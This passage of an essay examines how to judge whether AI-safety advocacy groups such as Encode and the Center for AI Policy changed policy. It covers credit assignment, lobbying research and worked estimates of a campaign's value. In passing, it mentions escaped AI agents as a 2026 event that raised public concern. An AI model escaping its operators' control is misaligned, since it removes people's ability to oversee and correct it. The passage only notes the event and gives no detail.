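Campaigning can also distort an advocate's own judgment, an effect the experiments on trust did not measure. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, told 80,000 Hours that advocates have to practice "two opposite habits of mind," and that getting good at one tends to erode the other. Politics rewards persuasion, so an advocate can master a message without asking whether they believe it. AI safety researchers question even offhand remarks. Revanur credits that habit for the field's record of being right early, but it is not enough to pass laws.

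She calls the two roles the soldier, who fights for a position, and the scout, who tries to find out what is true. Some activists think the danger of mixing them is exaggerated, because a person can plan a protest with an open mind and then commit to it fully on the day.

Revanur started campaigning very young and at first didn't think catastrophic risk was important. She says she changed her mind only because she stepped back and asked whether she was wrong. She advises other advocates to do this regularly and to spend time with people who value "unmotivated disagreement."

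Her own example led her toward the views of the AI safety movement. Advocates probably find it harder to admit that their own campaign was a mistake. Revanur partly did so in the same interview, when she said that SB 1047, which Encode had co-sponsored, might have made things worse by being too aggressive too soon.

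## Judging whether advocacy changed anything

Revanur's doubt about SB 1047 is hard to settle because nobody can see what California would have done without the bill. A campaign's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign. If a legislature would have passed the same law anyway, the campaign had no impact on the law.

Advocates cite several kinds of results, and a group can achieve one without achieving the next. The table's figures for the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) come from Green-Lowe, who led it.

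| Outcome | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | CAIP's 20 events, 46 press appearances and 122 blog posts in under two years | Whether legislators paid attention |
| Access | CAIP's repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers | Whether the meetings changed a decision |
| Legal text | The audit requirement in Illinois SB 315 | Whether developers will behave differently |
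| Reduced risk | A developer fixes a dangerous flaw that an auditor found | Whether the developer would have found it anyway |

### Why credit is hard to assign

Suppose a bill has a 20 percent chance of passing with no campaign, 30 percent if either of two groups campaigns alone, and 60 percent if both do. If either group dropped out, the chance would fall by 30 points, so each can honestly claim 30 points of impact. Their claims add up to 60 points, but the two campaigns together raised the chance by only 40.

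One way to divide credit between two groups is the Shapley value, which averages what a group adds when it joins first (10 points) and when it joins last (30 points). Each group then gets credit for 20 points. Credit is harder to divide in real coalitions. SB 53 had three sponsors and Anthropic's support, and nobody knows how the bill would have done without one of them.

Outside events make it harder to judge whether advocacy changed anything. The share of Americans who considered AI a top issue tripled between December 2025 and October 2026, a period that included the escaped AI agents and the public resignations from AI companies. If a group began advertising in the summer of 2026, the rise in concern would be very weak evidence that its ads worked.

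A shock can also make earlier work more valuable. A group that prepares for an emergency, as CAIP did, could look useless for years and then matter a great deal if one happens.

### What political scientists have found

Most attempts to change federal policy fail. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 issues between 1999 and 2002. To avoid studying only famous fights, they drew organizations at random from lobbying reports, giving more active ones a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each about the last issue they had worked on. They then followed the issues for about four years. Policy did not change on 58 of them, changed modestly on 13 and changed significantly on 27.

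Money made little difference. The side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying money or members, won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance. One reason is that rich groups attract rich opponents. Another is that rich groups often work alongside poor ones, so both share wins and losses. Existing policy may also already reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier years.

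Support from the White House mattered more. In the researchers' statistical model, defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was.

So far, AI safety groups have helped defend existing policy against preemption but have failed to change it by getting binding rules from Congress. The study's results would predict roughly this outcome even for groups with little influence. Holding off preemption after President Trump had called for a single national standard is more impressive. But the study is old and covers only the federal government, and the safety groups won their main victories in the states.

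Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the two sides' total spending cancels out, but the positions of a small top tier of interest groups still affect policy. If so, OpenAI's and Anthropic's support may have mattered more in Illinois than anyone's budget. But Baumgartner and colleagues found no link between winning and having allies on *Fortune*'s list of the most powerful lobbies.

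Experiments can isolate the effect of a single tactic. The political scientist Daniel Bergan randomly chose which New Hampshire legislators would get emails from supporters of smoke-free workplaces. The emails had a significant effect on two pivotal votes, according to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020). *Writing Your Representatives*, an online post that favors such campaigns, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator.

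Bergan and a colleague later tested phone calls about a Michigan bill on school bullying. A consulting firm called constituents and connected willing ones to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill, and extra calls made no difference (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicized or more partisan issues. A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, whereas members of Congress were getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. The experiments are therefore a better guide to an obscure state transparency bill than to the Senate talks of 2026.

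*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes four experiments in two state legislatures in which briefings and research summaries from three lobbyists had no detectable effect on legislators' public support for bills. But when a legislative staff member gave the same briefings on veterans' bills, support rose by about 4 percentage points. These results are discouraging for groups that rely on briefings, and they suggest that a fellow working inside a congressional office may be more persuasive than an advocate who visits it. However, the lobbyists contacted legislators only once or twice about each issue, and many lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships built over years.

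Donors get better access to Congress than other constituents. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO asked 191 House offices to meet local members who had all given money to political campaigns. It told 64 offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors, and told the other 127 only that they were constituents. The representative or chief of staff agreed to 8 of the 64 meetings (12.5 percent) in the first group and 3 of the 127 (2.4 percent) in the second. The bill gained only nine cosponsors, in equal proportions from the two groups, and never got a vote. The experiment is good evidence that donating buys access, but not that access changes laws.

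Persuading voters is harder still, at least in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 49 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. There were rare exceptions, such as when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. Contact long before election day also had an effect, but it faded. These results do not show whether ads moved votes in primaries such as the one in Manhattan, where voters could not choose by party.

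### Methods an evaluator can use

An evaluator without an experiment can still learn a lot from documents and interviews. One method is to compare a bill's drafts with its final text, which works best when groups publish their requests. The evaluator lists every change, notes who asked for it and when, and checks whether anyone else had asked for the same thing. Anthropic's influence on SB 1047 is unusually easy to see because it requested most of the August 2024 amendments in a letter about three weeks before they were made.

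Similar wording alone is weaker evidence of influence. Green-Lowe says that a letter from Representative Tom Kean Jr. to AI chief executives echoed CAIP's questionnaire for candidates, but both could have drawn on language that was already common.

Congressional staff can explain why an office changed its position, but they may also say what the listener wants to hear. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a survey in which senior staff rated individual messages from constituents as more influential than lobbyists, but it also reports that lobbyists said the opposite. An evaluator should ask staff what changed the office's mind before mentioning any advocacy group, interview opponents too, and check the answers against calendars and emails.

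Comparing similar states can help separate a campaign's effect from that of national events. If support for audits among legislators rises from 30 to 50 percent in a state with a campaign, and from 30 to 42 percent in a similar state without one, the campaign's estimated effect is 8 points, not 20. But advocates choose states where they expect to do well, which makes the campaign look more effective than it was. States also copy each other's laws. Illinois borrowed from California and New York, so comparing it with either state would miss part of the earlier campaigns' effect.

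Forecasts recorded before a vote stop people from deciding afterward that the result was inevitable. Forecasters estimate a bill's chances before the campaign starts and again before the vote, and explain any change. If the estimate rises from 20 to 35 percent because a committee chair has endorsed the bill, the evaluator can investigate who persuaded the chair. A bill with a 35 percent chance usually fails, so one vote cannot show whether the forecast was good, and forecasters need a record on many bills.

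Process tracing brings this evidence together to test an explanation of a single event:

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could count against it.
2. List the other plausible explanations.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts about who acted, when and why.
4. Look for evidence that fits one explanation but not the others.
5. Give the most weight to evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false.

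### Did safety groups defeat the 2025 moratorium?

A testable claim is that the ten-year ban on state AI laws, or the five-year compromise that replaced it, would have become law in July 2025 if safety groups had not campaigned against it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is poor evidence either way, because it came after Senator Marsha Blackburn had abandoned her compromise with Ted Cruz. It is harder to explain why the moratorium depended on so few votes.

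| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' lobbying | Encode reported lobbying on the moratorium that spring | No public record shows that it changed a senator's position |
| Republican state officials | Seventeen governors wrote to Senate leaders on June 27 | Blackburn still made her compromise two days later |
| Child safety and music interests | Blackburn cited children and creators when she withdrew | She had accepted exemptions for both the day before |
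| Senate budget rules | Cruz had to tie the ban to funding, which created new objections | The revised version was still in the bill when the Senate voted |
| Ordinary resistance to change | Most proposals to change federal policy fail | The House had already passed this one, in a larger package |

Encode's lobbying report shows that the group was active, so it could have helped defeat the moratorium. But the report covers only $50,000 of spending, part of it on the defense bill. State attorneys general wrote to Congress three days before more than 100 organizations sent their own letter, so that letter cannot have prompted the attorneys general to write, although private conversations might have. Blackburn's stated reasons for opposing the moratorium were unrelated to catastrophic risk.

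Revanur told Qureshi, more modestly, that a "team effort" had helped hold off preemption, and that some of the groups would not have found each other without active coordination. An evaluator could test this by asking child safety and music groups when they first heard about the moratorium, and from whom. Revanur also said that supporters of preemption had failed to build their own coalition because industry groups, trade associations and the White House disagreed about how much to concede. If she is right, her opponents' disunity also helped hold off preemption.

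On the public evidence, state officials and Blackburn's concerns about children and musicians probably contributed more to the moratorium's defeat in July 2025 than safety groups did. The safety groups may have helped bring opponents together, but the moratorium could easily have failed without them. They may deserve more credit for the later rounds, when the president was openly pushing for preemption and Encode was coordinating a much larger coalition. Records of meetings with Blackburn's staff could change this assessment.

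### A worked estimate of impact

Funders have to estimate a campaign's impact before deciding whether to pay for it. Suppose a group spends $1 million as part of a coalition supporting a state transparency law. The coalition raises the law's chance of passing from 30 to 40 percent, and the group deserves half the credit.

To value the law, suppose it reduces the annual chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. This prevents $10 million of expected damage a year. If compliance and enforcement cost $2 million a year and the law lasts five years, it is worth $40 million. Then:

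expected benefit = (0.40 − 0.30) × 0.50 × $40 million = $2 million

The group produces $2 of expected benefit for each dollar it spends. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Benefit per dollar | Optimistic value | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of passage | 1 point | $0.20 | 20 points | $4 |
| Group's share of the credit | 10% | $0.40 | 100% | $4 |
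| Value of the law | $4 million | $0.20 | $400 million | $20 |
| Group's cost | $2 million | $1 | $500,000 | $4 |

The benefit per dollar ranges from a fifth of a cent with all four pessimistic values to $160 with all four optimistic ones, which is 80,000 times as much. The group's cost is the only input that anyone can look up. The value of the law has the widest range here, and better evidence about lobbying would not narrow it.

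The estimate also leaves out the harm a weak law can do by making a stronger one less likely. Suppose the state would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of later passing a stronger law worth $150 million, and the weaker law cuts that chance to 10 percent because legislators think they have dealt with the problem. That expected loss of $15 million reduces the weaker law's value to $25 million, and the group's expected benefit falls from $2 million to $1.25 million.

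Suppose the campaign also provokes a backlash that adds one percentage point to the chance that Congress overrides existing state laws worth $100 million. The expected loss is $1 million, and the group is responsible for half of it. The group's benefit falls to $750,000, which is less than it spent.

The new law could instead make the stronger one more likely. If it raised the chance from 20 to 30 percent, the group's benefit would be $2.75 million before any backlash. New York's experience supports the worry about weak precedents, and Illinois's supports the hope that one law helps a stronger one pass, so a funder should calculate the benefit both ways. Helping to pass a law that does nothing to reduce risk does harm, because such a law has only drawbacks.

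### What published evaluations leave out

Funders do not always explain how they judge advocacy, as CAIP found in 2025. In his appeal for money, Green-Lowe distinguished the group's activities from their results. For results, he cited edits that offices accepted, invitations to submit proposals, and press releases in which three offices quoted CAIP's endorsements. These are good evidence of access. He also credited CAIP with shifting press coverage of AI safety from suspicion about its funders to support for its policies. But he did not show that coverage would have been worse without CAIP, and accusations about billionaire donors returned to the news within months.

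In an account of Encode, Qureshi counts SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the group's major victories but does not estimate how likely either law was to pass without Encode's work. Revanur sees the laws' main value in building states' capacity to regulate, so an evaluator could try to measure that capacity, for example by counting the specialists a state hires and the incident reports it follows up.

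Revanur described Encode's approach to uncertainty as "if you do everything, you will win." This may be a sensible strategy, but it makes victories weaker evidence of skill. If a group joins ten independent campaigns that each have a 20 percent chance of success regardless of what it does, it has an 89 percent chance of at least one win. Evaluators should count all of a group's campaigns, including those in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee that produced no law.

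It would be hard to judge how much Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) influenced the chip bills, because national security conservatives already supported the bills. An evaluator would have to find out which votes or provisions depended on ARI. The assessment of ControlAI by lgonza and a coauthor compares the group with other British campaigns, but it mainly measures how quickly politicians signed up, which is closer to access than to legal change.

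*Writing Your Representatives* comes closest to a full cost estimate. It combines Bergan's two experiments with data on past votes to estimate the cost of changing one legislative outcome through constituent messages. Most of that cost is the value of the volunteers' time.

| Legislature | Median cost of changing one outcome | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $440,000 | $31,000 to $3.8 million |
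| California | $3.1 million | $220,000 to $27 million |
| US Congress | $58 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The author extrapolated the figure for Congress from the state results, scaling them up by population and then doubling the cost because Congress gets more attention. The model also stops at the legislature's vote, so SB 1047 would count as a success despite the veto. The author would probably pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and thinks this would do more good than the same amount spent on more technical safety research. The post does not estimate the value of either.
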